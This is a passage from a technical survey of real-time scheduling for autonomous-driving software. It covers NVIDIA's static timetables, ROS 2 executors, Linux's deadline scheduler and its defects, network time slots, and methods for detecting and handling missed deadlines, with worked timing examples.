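| Perception | Two CPU cores and the GPU | 100 ms | Three camera frames, 33.33 ms apart, and one radar frame |
| Control | One CPU core | 10 ms | One control frame |

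A frame here is one pass through a group of tasks. The first camera frame and the radar frame start together at the beginning of each 100 ms period. Control tasks never wait for perception tasks to release a core, even when the scene is crowded.

The 33.33 ms period keeps the timetable short. In the running example, the camera's period is 33 ms, so the pattern repeats every 3.3 s and the timetable has to place 463 jobs. If the camera's period were exactly a third of 100 ms, the pattern would repeat every 100 ms and contain 14 jobs.

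The two partitions run on separate time bases, so their frames don't line up. A task can depend only on tasks that run at the same rate in the same partition. Results pass between parts with different rates through a channel. If the sender runs more often than the receiver, the channel can either queue every result or keep only the newest. If the sender runs less often, the receiver can reuse the last result. The timetable therefore doesn't contain the whole path from camera to brakes, and engineers still have to add the time data waits between parts, as they would for any other cause-effect chain.

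### Two cameras in 14 ms

NVIDIA's second example has one CPU core, one GPU and a 14 ms slot for processing two cameras. Reading both cameras takes 3 ms on the core. Each camera's data then needs 3 ms of preparation on the core and 4 ms on the GPU, and a final step takes another 3 ms on the core. The times in the table are calculated from these bounds.

| Step | Both cameras | One camera |
|---|---|---|
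| Read both cameras (core) | 0–3 ms | 0–3 ms |
| Prepare first image (core) | 3–6 ms | 3–6 ms |
| Process first image (GPU) | 6–10 ms | 6–10 ms |
| Prepare second image (core) | 6–9 ms | – |
| Process second image (GPU) | 10–14 ms | – |
| Combine results (core) | 14–17 ms | 10–13 ms |

Processing both cameras takes 17 ms and misses the slot by 3 ms. A second core wouldn't help, because the two GPU tasks would still have to run one after the other.

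NVIDIA's solution is to have STM process camera 1 in one frame and camera 2 in the next, which takes 13 ms and fits. The slot is long enough for whichever camera needs more time. The example runs two frames in each 100 ms partition, so the vehicle processes each camera once per 100 ms instead of twice.

Alternating between cameras makes sense only if something else fixes the slot at 14 ms. If frames ran back to back, the software would process each camera every 17 ms with 17 ms slots, but only every 28 ms if it alternated in 14 ms slots.

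### When a task overruns its slot

A timetable is only as reliable as the execution-time bounds it uses, which are rarely true worst cases. In a 2023 thread on the company's developer forum, *How do I find an appropriate WCET value for a runnable?*, NVIDIA staff advised choosing a percentile of the measured times. The 99th percentile gives a large cushion but can waste capacity, while the 50th causes many overruns because it gives no cushion. Even with the 99th, a task that runs 30 times a second exceeds its "worst-case" time about once every 3.3 s.

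TTTech Auto, which sells a rival scheduling platform called MotionWise, has the same difficulty. According to the company's *Real-Time Scheduling for Safe Autonomous Driving*, engineers who can't estimate the worst case accurately adjust the time budgets step by step to make overruns rare. In both products, the timetable is good evidence that tasks finish on time if their bounds are right (the third premise), but it adds little evidence that the bounds are right (the second).

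STM doesn't interrupt a task that runs too long, but time saved elsewhere in the frame can make up for the overrun. In the one-camera timetable, if reading takes 4 ms instead of 3 and the GPU takes 3 ms instead of 4, the later tasks shift and the frame still ends at 13 ms.

NVIDIA's *Epoch Boundaries* describes two policies engineers can choose between when a whole frame overruns. Under the first, the next frame waits for the next multiple of the period. If a frame with a 100 ms period finishes at 101 ms, the next one starts at 200 ms, and a vehicle at 30 m/s travels about 3 m during the 99 ms wait. Under the second, the next frame starts immediately, at 101 ms. This shortens the delay, but the frame no longer starts at its scheduled time. Neither policy is a safety response, which has to come from elsewhere in the vehicle.

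Under both policies, a frame can't begin until the previous one has finished, but Saito and colleagues' computer overlaps work on successive images. To do the same in STM, engineers would have to split the path into several groups of tasks and pass data between them through channels.

### Switching between timetables

A vehicle needs different functions for parking and motorway driving, so a single timetable would reserve time for tasks that aren't needed in the current mode. TTTech Auto recommends a separate timetable for each mode, including emergency modes. Stammler and colleagues' program computes one for every mode and then the transitions between them.

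According to NVIDIA's *Schedule Manager*, STM needs all its timetables at start-up and can switch between them in two ways. One is a complete swap, in which every partition finishes its current frame and stops before the new timetable starts. In NVIDIA's example, control could finish within 10 ms and then sit idle for most of another 100 ms while perception completes its frame.

The other method switches each partition as soon as it finishes, so control can continue without that gap. But both timetables must divide the hardware in the same way. A switch to parking mode could therefore change what runs in the perception partition but couldn't move one of its cores to control. If software requests a switch between timetables that divide the hardware differently, STM reports an error and exits. An incorrect request is therefore a hazard, and engineers have to test every switch the vehicle might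 make.

### Whether STM is still current

STM belongs to the Orin generation of NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA introduced it to developers in version 6.0.6 of its vehicle operating system, along with the Compute Graph Framework, a tool for building driving software. STM was the framework's only scheduler. The newer Thor chip uses version 7 of the operating system, and NVIDIA's *Overview* of the change says that Orin computers cannot upgrade to that version.

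NVIDIA removed the Compute Graph Framework from version 7.0.3. When a developer asked for a replacement in the forum thread *Drive OS 7 CGF support + Camera support*, NVIDIA staff said to call the company's driving libraries directly and didn't mention STM. An unofficial copy of NVIDIA's documentation list includes STM guides for Orin but none for Thor, and the most recent thread listed under STM on NVIDIA's forum dates from May 2024. NVIDIA therefore probably no longer offers STM to outside developers on its newest platform, but it doesn't appear to have announced this.

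### Fixing when tasks read and write

A timetable like STM's fixes the order of tasks, but a result still becomes available whenever its task finishes. *Logical execution time* (LET) fixes that time too. Each job reads its inputs at its release and publishes its result at the end of a set interval, even if it finishes earlier.

With LET, which job uses which result depends only on the clock, so an early finish cannot change the reaction time. In the running example without LET, a control job that finished 1 ms early lengthened the reaction to a lorry from 103 to 203 ms. Engineers can also move a LET task to another core or a faster chip without changing the vehicle's behaviour, as long as the task still finishes within its interval.

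The intervals add delay, and the amount depends on their length. The table adds up the parts of the longest reaction time in the running example, for an event just after the camera takes an image. In the first column, each interval lasts a full period, which is the usual choice. In the second, it lasts only as long as the task's worst-case response time.

| Stage | Full period | Worst-case response time |
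|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Camera result appears | 33 ms | 14 ms |
| Wait for the next planning job | 99 ms | 99 ms |
| Plan appears | 100 ms | 64 ms |
| Wait for the next control job | 0 ms | 6 ms |
| Command appears | 10 ms | 2 ms |
| Longest reaction | 275 ms | 218 ms |

Without LET, the tightest bound given earlier for this chain was 209 ms. Full-period intervals add 66 ms, or 2 m of travel at 30 m/s, while the shorter intervals add only 9 ms. But the shorter intervals leave no spare time, so if planning exceeds its worst-case response time at all, its result is late. A full-period interval lets planning exceed that time by up to 36 ms.

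### Time slots on the network

Commands and sensor data also cross the vehicle's network, where they can queue behind other traffic. A *time-triggered network* reserves a fixed time slot for each important message and leaves the remaining time for ordinary traffic.

Suppose the braking command has a network slot every 10 ms. If the control task publishes the command just after a slot closes, the command waits almost 10 ms for the next slot, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels almost 0.3 m. If the slot opens just after the task publishes, there is almost no wait. TTTech Auto therefore plans the network's timetable together with the timetables of all the computers on the network.

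Reserved slots also waste some network capacity. A switch that can't interrupt a message has to hold back ordinary traffic shortly before each slot so that the line is free when the slot opens. A full-length Ethernet message takes about 0.12 ms at 100 Mbit/s, so if slots are 10 ms apart, this can waste about 1% of the line's capacity.

The timetables work only if the computers agree on the time. If two clocks differ by 50 parts per million, they drift apart by 50 µs every second. With a 10 ms cycle, a slot that first opened just after the command was ready would shift by a full cycle in 200 s, and the command's wait would range from almost nothing to almost 10 ms. The computers therefore have to correct their clocks continually, and the slots need a margin for the remaining error.

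Cameras have the same problem if they run on their own clocks. With the same difference of 50 parts per million, a camera that takes an image every 33.33 ms drifts by a whole frame in about 11 minutes. During that time, the wait between an image's arrival and its slot gradually shifts across the range from 0 to 33 ms, and the computer once either misses an image or uses one twice. Engineers can avoid this by triggering the camera from the computer's clock. TTTech Auto instead lets each image's arrival start its processing, within time that the timetable reserves for such events.

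### Idle time and frequent changes

Timetables can waste processing time. Computing on PerceptIn's shuttle took 164 ms on average and 740 ms in the slowest run. A timetable that reserved 740 ms for every run would leave 78% of that time unused on average. Giving control its own core can also waste processing time. In the running example, control needs 2 ms in every 10 ms, so its core would be idle 80% of the time.

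STM and MotionWise offer partial remedies. STM starts later tasks early if earlier ones finish ahead of time, but the time left at the end of a frame stays unused unless other work can fill it. MotionWise lets a chain of perception tasks run as soon as their data is ready, and sets one time limit for the whole chain instead of a slot for each task. This limit can be shorter than the sum of the slots if the tasks are unlikely to all be slow at once, but then it is no longer a worst-case bound.

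Timetables also need rebuilding when the software changes. Cruise described how its engineers constantly retrained its neural networks and put the new versions through automated tests before using them on the road. Under a static schedule, every network whose running time changed could require a new timetable. A compiler can produce one automatically, and partitions limit how much has to change, so a slower camera network needn't alter the control timetable. Replacing the timing evidence is harder, because a new timetable changes which programs run at the same time, and so how they compete for memory. Old measurements may no longer apply, even to unmodified tasks.

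### When the critical path changes with the scene

In 2023, Cruise argued for an adaptive scheduler mainly because the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the total delay, changes with the road scene. It wanted a scheduler that identified the current critical path and reserved hardware for it, leaving the rest for other tasks. Cruise was criticising the schedulers that chip makers supply, such as CUDA's, which tie each stream of work to a fixed priority. It didn't mention STM, but a fixed timetable is open to the same criticism.

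In a hypothetical vehicle, two neural networks, one for objects and one for the road surface, each need the GPU for 10 ms. Each then runs a further step on its own CPU core, which takes 5 ms in a simple scene and up to 30 ms in a difficult one. The vehicle needs both results before it can plan.

| Scene | Object network first | Road network first |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded street (objects 30 ms, road 5 ms) | 40 ms | 50 ms |
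| Roadworks (objects 5 ms, road 30 ms) | 50 ms | 40 ms |
| Crowded roadworks (both 30 ms) | 50 ms | 50 ms |

A scheduler that always chose the right order would finish in 40 ms in the first two scenes. Each fixed order takes 50 ms in one of those scenes. In the third scene, the order makes no difference.

If the deadline is 50 ms, a single timetable is enough, and adapting to the scene only makes some results arrive earlier. If the deadline is 45 ms, neither timetable meets it in all three scenes, and the adaptive scheduler still misses it at crowded roadworks. The adaptive scheduler would miss fewer deadlines, which matters on the road, but it couldn't support a guarantee unless engineers excluded that scene or limited the work done in it.

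Engineers could get much of the same benefit by preparing a timetable for each kind of scene and switching between them. The vehicle would have to recognise the scene before the GPU work started, as it would with an adaptive scheduler. With STM, it could switch only at the end of a frame, so the first frame after the scene changes might run in the slower order. But engineers could check two timetables and the switch between them, instead of every decision an adaptive scheduler might make.

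Cruise presented sound evidence that delay varies with the scene, but it didn't show that adapting to the scene shortens the longest delay. It published no measurements comparing its scheduler with a timetable, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

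## Schedulers that decide while the vehicle drives

Driving software built on ROS 2, such as Autoware, normally has no timetable, so two schedulers decide what runs while the vehicle drives. The operating system, usually Linux, decides which threads run on the processor cores. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs on one core at a time. Within a thread, the ROS 2 executor decides which waiting callback runs next. The classical proofs apply to a single scheduler that always picks the most urgent ready job. The fourth premise of a deadline guarantee therefore depends on whether these two schedulers, and the software that carries messages between programs, behave as the proofs require.

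### How the default executor picks callbacks

Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, describe the default executor's cycle:

1. When the executor has nothing left to run, it checks which callbacks are ready and puts them in a list called the wait set.
2. It runs everything in the wait set, one callback at a time, each to completion. Timers go first, then callbacks that respond to messages, then other types. Within a type, callbacks run in the order in which the program created them.
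3. Anything that becomes ready in the meantime waits until the wait set is empty.

Suppose one executor runs four routine timer callbacks, each taking 10 ms, and an emergency-stop callback that responds to a message and takes 1 ms. All four timers are due at time 0, and the stop message arrives at 1 ms. The executor has already filled its wait set, so it runs all four timer callbacks first. The stop callback starts at 40 ms and finishes at 41 ms.

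Giving the thread the highest priority in Linux doesn't help, because all five callbacks run in that thread. It only lets the routine callbacks delay other programs too. If two of the timers are due again by 40 ms, their callbacks also run before the stop callback, which then finishes at 61 ms.

The wait set also holds at most one job of each callback, so the executor can skip jobs. If one executor ran the three tasks of the running example as timers, control would run at 0 ms and next at 42 ms, after the first planning job. That second run would replace the four jobs due at 10, 20, 30 and 40 ms. In the first 100 ms, control would run seven times instead of ten. A test that timed only the jobs that ran would not count the three skipped jobs as late.

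These rules apply to ROS 2 releases from 2020 to 2024. In earlier releases, timers did not have to wait for the wait set to empty. Developers have since moved towards running the wait set in order of arrival, and Casini and colleagues are unsure whether this change will last. An analysis of one release may therefore be wrong for the next.

### Bounds for the executor as shipped

Casini, Blass and colleagues published the first response-time analysis of ROS 2 in 2019. It needs three limits: the longest time each callback can take, the most times it can be triggered in any interval of a given length, and the least processor time the operating system gives the executor's thread in any such interval.

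The third limit can have a large effect. If Linux reserves 5 ms in every 10 ms for the thread, the thread might receive its share at the start of one period and at the end of the next, which leaves a gap of 10 ms. After that it gets 5 ms in every 10. In the worst case, the 41 ms of callbacks in the stop example take 91 ms.

The 2019 analysis adds up the bounds of the callbacks along a chain and gives a tighter bound for stretches that stay in one executor. The engineer supplies the message delivery time as an input.

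Later work tightened the bounds and used them to improve designs. In 2020, researchers found that a chain's latency depends mainly on the priority of its last callback, and recommended raising that priority. In 2024, Teper and colleagues bounded reaction time and data age for chains that cross several executors. They used an optimisation program to choose priorities, timer periods and the executor for each part. On the software of an autonomous racing car, these choices lowered the proven bound by up to 50.2% and the longest measured latency by 19.8%.

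PiCAS, a scheduler from 2021, changes the executor. Choi's *On the Design and Analysis of Autonomous Real-Time Systems* describes it as prioritizing critical chains across the layers of the system, whereas the default executor aims for fairness. PiCAS also divides the software among executors to reduce interference between chains, and it comes with a latency analysis. Its public code was written for a ROS 2 release from 2019 and last changed in February 2023, so a team using a current release would have to adapt it.

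ROS 2 also offers an executor with several threads. But by default, all callbacks in a node (a ROS 2 program component) belong to one group whose members never run at the same time. This protects the data they share, but it also means that extra threads can't speed up such a node.

Additional threads can even delay a callback. While one callback in a group runs, another thread may refill the wait set and add new jobs of more urgent callbacks from the same group. Those jobs run first, and this can happen repeatedly. In 2024, Teper and colleagues showed that a less urgent callback may never run. Two published response-time analyses had overlooked such cases, so their bounds did not cover all of the real executor's possible behavior. Teper and colleagues proposed a change to the executor and proved that it prevents starvation.

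### Restoring classical scheduling

Recent work mostly tries to make ROS 2 fit existing scheduling theory, so that ROS 2 no longer needs its own. The table shows when the stop callback finishes under each design if its message arrives at 1 ms while the four routine callbacks are already waiting.

| Executor | Stop callback finishes at |
|---|---|
| Default, one thread | 41 ms or later |
| Events executor as shipped | 41 ms |
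| Events executor with priorities | 11 ms |
| Preemptive, with the stop callback in a more urgent thread | 2 ms |

ROS 2 has included the events executor since 2023. It queues each event as it happens and chooses the next callback after each one finishes. It doesn't skip a timer job when an earlier callback runs long. But it runs callbacks in order of arrival, so the stop callback still waits behind all four routine callbacks.

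In *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024) replace this queue with one ordered by priority or deadline. They also give the thread that releases timer jobs a higher priority than the thread that runs them, so that releases happen on time. They show that the modified executor behaves like a classical non-preemptive scheduler, in which an urgent job waits for at most one less urgent job. Engineers can then use the standard response-time recurrence, with the longest of the less urgent callbacks as the blocking time. They report fewer dropped jobs and shorter worst-case response times than with the default executor.

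Control still can't safely share an executor with the 30 ms planner, so engineers have to split the planner into shorter callbacks or move it to another thread.

That analysis covers timers and simple chains. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (Bell, Teper and colleagues, 2025) extends it to graphs that branch and merge. A ROS 2 callback with two sources runs once for every message from either source, whereas a part in a classical graph waits for all its inputs. Bell and colleagues therefore count such a callback once per source, which turns the graph into a set of trees.

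The executor also has to give each callback the priority of the job that triggered it, but a ROS 2 message doesn't identify that job. Bell and colleagues solve this by keeping newly triggered callbacks in a separate queue, where each takes the priority of the callback that has just run. They prove that this produces the same schedule as a conventional graph scheduler.

The proof applies to one core. It assumes that the graph has no loops and that callbacks have bounded execution times, start no threads, and do not wait for input. The middleware must also deliver the newest message first, which is not yet standard in ROS 2.

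Two other designs from 2025 allow preemption. *Ros RT* (Liu, Wagle and colleagues, 2025) hands callbacks to a set of operating-system threads and does not use the wait set. According to Casini and colleagues, it supports both fixed-priority and earliest-deadline-first scheduling for arbitrary workloads. The design comes from James Anderson's group at the University of North Carolina. In the group's 2024 project description, *Enabling Safe Innovation for Autonomy*, Anderson, Alterovitz and Wang called ROS "fundamentally broken" for applications that need real-time safety certification.

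The other design gives each callback its own thread, so that engineers can set a priority, a scheduling rule and a core for every callback directly in Linux. Ishikawa-Aso and Kato, together with Yano and Azumi, proposed it in 2025. The executor then makes no scheduling decisions, and engineers can apply classical theory to the threads. This requires that:

- each callback has its own group, so programmers protect shared data with locks instead
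- a callback never becomes ready again before its previous run has finished.

The second condition can fail during an overload, when a guarantee matters most. For example, a camera callback violates it by taking 40 ms when images arrive every 33 ms.

The extra threads cause more switching between threads and between program and kernel. In tests on a desktop-class processor with up to 24 callbacks per node, the number of switches was at most about 1.4 times that of the single-threaded executor when messages passed between processes, and at most about five times when they passed within one process. These counts don't measure running time. Ishikawa-Aso and colleagues left tests on Autoware to future work.

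### Getting the message to the executor

The table of finishing times assumed that the stop message reached the executor at 1 ms. Most ROS 2 systems send messages between programs through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communication standard with several competing implementations. In one of them, FastDDS, a message can take two routes:

- In synchronous mode, the callback that publishes the message also sends it, and can't continue until it has done so.
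- In asynchronous mode, the callback hands the message to a separate sending thread and continues.

On the receiving side, another thread usually takes the message and passes it to the executor. Application programmers don't create these threads, so they can easily leave them out of a timing analysis.

Suppose engineers give planning a high real-time priority but leave the sending thread at ordinary priority on the same core. If the stop message reaches the sending thread just as a 30 ms planning job starts, the thread can't send it until the job finishes. The stop callback's priority doesn't help, because the message hasn't triggered that callback yet. *Cros-Rt* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, addresses this by aligning priorities across the application, the middleware and the kernel.

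Researchers have also modelled the sending and receiving threads of FastDDS and included them in end-to-end bounds. But each DDS implementation has its own threads and settings, so a team that changes its DDS supplier needs a new analysis.

Copying adds further delay. A 6.2 MB full-HD image takes about 1.2 ms to copy at 5 GB/s. If four programs receive the image and each delivery needs two copies, copying takes about 10 ms per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is 30% of a core's time, plus memory traffic that slows other programs.

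With zero-copy transport, the sender writes an image once into memory that the other programs can read, then sends only its location, so the delivery time doesn't depend on the image's size. A shared-memory scheme by He and Shi nearly halved the delay of a full-size vehicle running Autoware.

Agnocast, a 2025 zero-copy design for ROS 2 by Ishikawa-Aso and colleagues, supports messages of variable size, such as lidar scans, which earlier zero-copy systems couldn't handle. In zero-copy transport, the sender can't reuse a message's memory until every receiver has finished with it. A slow receiver can therefore use up the available buffers, so engineers need a bound on how long each receiver holds a message.

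Casini and colleagues cite measurements in which even messages within a single process had an overhead that varied with the message settings and the structure of the workload.

### Apollo's Cyber RT

Baidu designed Cyber RT specifically for autonomous driving. It runs each task as a coroutine, a function that can pause and later resume where it left off. A limited set of Linux threads runs the coroutines. Whenever a coroutine pauses or finishes, its thread looks for the highest-priority coroutine that is ready to run. One mode shares the coroutines among a pool of threads, and another pins selected tasks to specific threads.

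In the stop example, a single Cyber RT thread would run the stop task after the first routine task, finishing at 11 ms like the events executor with priorities. The stop task has to wait for the routine task because one coroutine can't preempt another on the same thread. Cyber RT thus runs tasks in priority order by default, while ROS 2 users have to add this. In Cyber RT, programs on the same computer also exchange messages through shared memory, which avoids sending large ones through the network software.

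Researchers have studied Cyber RT much less than ROS 2, although Yano and Azumi cite an analysis of Cyber RT's reaction time and data age. A better default schedule doesn't make up for missing bounds, and Cyber RT did worse than ROS in the comparison of time disparity between combined sensor readings.

### Linux and its deadline scheduler

Linux can delay an urgent thread while the kernel, the core of the operating system, finishes work for another program. A set of changes called PREEMPT_RT reduces this delay. It moves most interrupt handling into threads that the scheduler can prioritize and lets urgent threads interrupt most kernel code. Standard Linux has included it since version 6.12, released in 2024.

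Some delay remains because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, sensor events still have to pass through the kernel and its scheduler. Engineers can reserve whole cores for urgent threads, but a machine with tens or hundreds of sensors and actuators soon runs out of cores.

Linux's earliest-deadline-first scheduler, SCHED_DEADLINE, also enforces CPU-time budgets. Each thread declares a budget and a period, for example 10 ms in every 33 ms for camera processing. When a thread uses up its budget, the scheduler pauses it until its next period begins.

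A time budget protects other tasks from an overrun. In the running example, three camera jobs of 17 ms in a row could make planning late. With a 10 ms budget, camera processing would have to stop after 10 ms and finish the remaining 7 ms in its next period, at least 40 ms after its release. Planning would be on time, but the camera result would be late. Whether that is safer depends on the vehicle, but the engineer knows in advance which task will be late.

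Before accepting a thread, Linux checks that the declared budgets add up to no more than 95% of the available processor time. On several cores, threads that pass this check can still miss their deadlines. The check was meant to guarantee only that lateness stays below some limit. The earlier example of nine tasks on eight cores would pass, although the large task finishes half a millisecond late.

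Later additions to Linux broke even this weaker guarantee. Tang, Anderson and Abeni (2021), in *On the Defectiveness of SCHED_DEADLINE w.r.t. Tardiness and Affinities*, found several cases in which Linux accepts a set of threads whose lateness can grow without limit:

- **Changed budgets.** Linux accepts a new budget at once, but the thread keeps what remains of its old one. Two threads on one core can take turns declaring 94 ms and 1 ms in every 100 ms, so that the declared total never exceeds 95%. With the right timing, each still receives 94 ms every time, and together they need 188% of the core.
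- **Power saving.** Suppose three threads each need 63 ms in every 100 ms on two cores. Linux accepts them because they need 1.89 cores' worth of time and the limit is 1.90. But one core always has at most one of the threads in its queue, so Linux slows that core to 63% of full speed. The two cores then do the work of 1.63, and the backlog grows by at least 26 ms every 100 ms.
- **Unequal cores.** On chips that mix fast and slow cores, the check adds up the cores' speeds, which isn't enough to limit lateness.

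They also found a problem relevant to perception, although they believe lateness stays bounded despite it. If a thread pauses briefly at the end of each job and wakes after its deadline, Linux starts its new period when it wakes. In their example, a thread that needed 63 ms every 100 ms received it only about every 120 ms. A thread that waits for a GPU could fall behind in the same way.

Casini and colleagues describe ROS-Llama, which monitors running ROS 2 software and adjusts the deadline scheduler's settings to meet the user's latency goals. On a small robot, it controlled latency under load better than Linux's default scheduler did. But changing a running thread's budget can invalidate Linux's check. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by making the thread leave the deadline scheduler and rejoin with its new budget.

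Researchers have only partly repaired the guarantee. Tang and colleagues wrote a patch for Linux 5.4 that limits lateness when each thread either stays on one core or can use all of them. Their proof assumes equal cores, no power saving and no changes to running threads' settings. *Extending Soft Real-Time Analysis for Heterogeneous Multiprocessors* (Tang, 2024) adds a patch for chips with two types of core. In March 2024, Anderson and colleagues still described the scheduler's response-time guarantees as compromised and planned further patches in a project due to end in December 2026. It is unclear whether standard Linux has adopted any of this work.

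Engineers can avoid most of these problems by giving each core its own group of deadline threads, with a fixed clock speed and fixed budgets. They can then apply the single-core test for earliest-deadline-first scheduling to each group. However, they can no longer move work between cores, and threads that pause in the middle of a job still need separate analysis.

### Certified systems, hypervisors and containers

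A real-time operating system such as QNX can offer stronger guarantees than Linux for handling input and output, and suppliers sell versions certified to safety standards. But Sinha and colleagues report that most real-time systems lack the software needed for GPUs, cameras and advanced networking, and that adding devices means rewriting their drivers. They say QNX is the only commercial one that supports CUDA, and it supports only a safety-certified subset. A perception network that uses functions outside that subset would have to be changed to run on QNX.

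Replacing Linux with QNX would not fix the ROS 2 executor either. If the five callbacks in the stop example ran in one default executor on QNX, the stop callback would still finish at 41 ms.

Many designs therefore combine operating systems. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, can run a certified operating system for control beside Linux for perception. If the virtual machines share a core, the hypervisor adds a third scheduler to divide the core's time between them. For example, if the control machine receives 5 ms in every 10 ms period, it may run at the start of one period and the end of the next, leaving a 10 ms gap. A 2 ms control job released at the start of that gap finishes 12 ms later and misses its 10 ms deadline, even though the machine has more than twice the processor time it needs. Giving each virtual machine its own cores removes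 this gap, but the machines still compete for memory.

Containers package programs separately while sharing one operating system kernel. They add another scheduler only if engineers also limit each container's processor time. Casini and colleagues describe tests in which Autoware, split into containers, matched or improved on the latency and jitter of an ordinary installation. Yano and Azumi report that Autoware runs nearly as fast under hypervisors and containers as directly on the hardware, except when it uses the disk. These measurements show low overhead in the conditions tested but don't bound the worst case. Programs that write logs or read map data from disk while the vehicle drives need separate tests.

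### Which combinations engineers can analyse

The table compares the main options for work that runs on CPU cores.

| Combination | What engineers can prove | What they must change or establish separately |
|---|---|---|
| Default ROS 2 executor on Linux | Often loose bounds on chains | Message delivery times, and a match between the analysis and the ROS 2 release |
| Events executor with a priority queue | Classical bounds without preemption | A replacement queue, and callbacks short enough not to block urgent ones |
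| One thread per callback, with fixed priorities | Classical bounds with preemption | Priorities of the message threads, and delays inside the kernel |
| Linux deadline scheduler, one group per core | Deadlines on each core | Fixed clock speeds and budgets, and the effect of pauses |
| Linux deadline scheduler across cores | Limited lateness in special cases | The research patches and the conditions of their proofs |

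Only the first of the three ROS 2 options uses ROS 2 as most teams install it, and it gives the weakest bounds. Running one thread per callback seems the most practical choice for new work, because engineers can use ordinary Linux priorities and don't need the deadline scheduler. The main weakness of this approach is the lack of published tests on a full driving system.

None of the five covers perception on a GPU. According to Casini and colleagues, the vast majority of work on ROS 2 scheduling covers only the CPU. Yano and Azumi concluded in July 2026 that no combination of existing layers yet gives a driving system whose safety can be fully guaranteed.

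Engineers can still analyse part of the vehicle's software well. *Real time ROS 2 applications made easy with cactus rt*, a talk at the ROS developers' conference, ROSCon, advised that ROS 2 executors are not generally designed for fast, regular timers, and that a 1,000 Hz control loop can run beside ROS 2 instead. A vehicle could run control this way, on a reserved core or a certified system, and leave perception to ROS 2 on Linux. If control needs 2 ms of work every 10 ms, it has 8 ms to spare for operating-system delays. It would keep issuing commands on time even if perception stopped, but those commands would follow an old trajectory, so control also has to check how old each trajectory is.

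## Detecting and handling missed deadlines

The fifth premise of a deadline guarantee is that if a task overruns despite the analysis, the vehicle can detect the overrun and reach a safe state in time. Detection uses up part of that time. Suppose a vehicle at 30 m/s needs 100 ms to detect a fault and another 100 ms to switch to its fallback. It travels 6 m before it starts to slow down, then another 112.5 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s².

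### Overruns, late jobs and late chains

Software can be late in three ways, shown here with the running example.

| Event | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun | A job runs longer than its stated bound | Camera jobs take 16 ms instead of 10, but every task still meets its deadline |
| Missed job deadline | A job finishes after its deadline | Three camera jobs in a row take 17 ms, and planning finishes late |
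| Missed chain deadline | A command comes too long after the event it responds to | Every job is on time, but the vehicle takes 200 ms to react to a lorry when it has only 163 ms |

An overrun is harmless if the schedule has enough spare time. A late job is dangerous if the vehicle has no adequate older result to use in the meantime. A late chain can directly cause a collision if the vehicle needs to avoid something. A monitor that checks jobs one at a time won't detect a late chain.

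### How many misses a vehicle can tolerate

A task is *weakly hard* if it can miss some deadlines, but only in a limited pattern. Two common limits are a maximum number of misses in a row and a maximum number in a window, such as six in any ten successive jobs.

Suppose a car has drifted from the centre of its lane. Each steering command that arrives on time halves the distance, and each missed command lets it grow by half. With six misses in ten jobs, the distance changes by a factor of

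1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71

The steering is stable because the error shrinks over every ten jobs. But the window limit allows six misses in a row, after which a car that started 0.2 m off centre would be 2.3 m off, in the next lane.

Limiting misses to two in a row is also not enough on its own, because if the steering repeatedly misses two commands and then receives one, the error grows by 12.5% each cycle. With both limits, the car is never more than 0.57 m off centre.

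A real vehicle's position, heading and turning rate affect one another, so the order of the misses matters more than it does here. The result also depends on whether the steering holds its last command or returns to neutral after a miss. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* proposes limiting how far errors may push a system from its ideal trajectory, instead of requiring it to meet every deadline.

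*AutoE2E*, by Bai, Wang and colleagues, shows how missed deadlines can come in a long burst. In its example, a car changes lanes on ice to pass another. To keep the car stable, the steering controller has to plan further ahead, which raises its computing time from 12.1 to 23.5 ms. Nearly every job then misses its deadline, and the system discards the late results, so the car keeps steering by a command several seconds old and could hit the car it is passing.

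### Watchdogs and AUTOSAR's three checks

A *watchdog* is a timer that software has to reset regularly. If the software stops doing so, the timer runs out and triggers a response, usually a restart.

AUTOSAR, a software standard that much of the car industry uses, defines three more specific checks. Programmers mark checkpoints in the code, and a supervising program records when each task passes them.

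| Check | What it verifies | A fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Alive supervision | The task passes a checkpoint the right number of times in a given period | Control runs seven times in 100 ms instead of ten |
| Deadline supervision | The time between two checkpoints is within set limits | A camera job takes 40 ms from start to finish |
| Logical supervision | The task passes its checkpoints in an allowed order | Planning publishes a trajectory without checking it for collisions |

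Engineers need to combine the checks. A job that hangs never reaches its second checkpoint, so a supervisor that compares times only at that point won't detect the hang. Alive supervision detects it, but only when its counting period ends. With a 100 ms period, a vehicle at 30 m/s can travel 3 m before the hang is detected.

All three checks can pass while a chain is late, because data also waits between tasks. To catch this, the software can attach each image's timestamp to the results computed from that image, and the control task can check the age of the data behind its trajectory. Yano and Azumi describe TILDE, a tool for ROS 2 systems that tracks the freshness of each message's data and detects missed deadlines while the vehicle drives.

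When a watchdog restarts a driving computer after a failed check, it also has to start a fallback that doesn't depend on that computer. If the restart takes 10 s, a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 300 m in the meantime.

### Predicting a miss

A check at the end of a chain of tasks detects a miss only after the deadline has passed. In *Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time*, Toba and Azumi (2024) give every job in a task graph a latest acceptable start time. If a job starts later than that, the vehicle can begin its fallback before the deadline.

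They work backwards from the deadline. In one of their examples, the final job has to finish by 100 ms and its execution time varies:

| Execution time | Probability | Latest start that meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 72% | 85 ms |
| 20 ms | 18% | 80 ms |
| 25 ms | 8% | 75 ms |
| 30 ms | 2% | 70 ms |

If the job starts at 78 ms, it has a 90% chance of taking 15 or 20 ms and finishing on time. Engineers choose the lowest probability they will accept. If they require 95%, the latest acceptable start is 75 ms, so a start at 78 ms raises an alarm. If they plan for the worst case, the limit is 70 ms.

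The method then combines probabilities to set the latest start times for earlier jobs. Suppose the previous job takes 10 ms with a probability of 80% and 20 ms otherwise, and its message takes 5 ms to arrive. At the 95% level, the job must start by 55 ms, so an alarm can come up to 45 ms before the deadline. Planning for the worst case would require the job to start by 45 ms.

Toba and Azumi tested the method on simulated random graphs modelled on Autoware. They overloaded the eight simulated cores to cause deadline misses.

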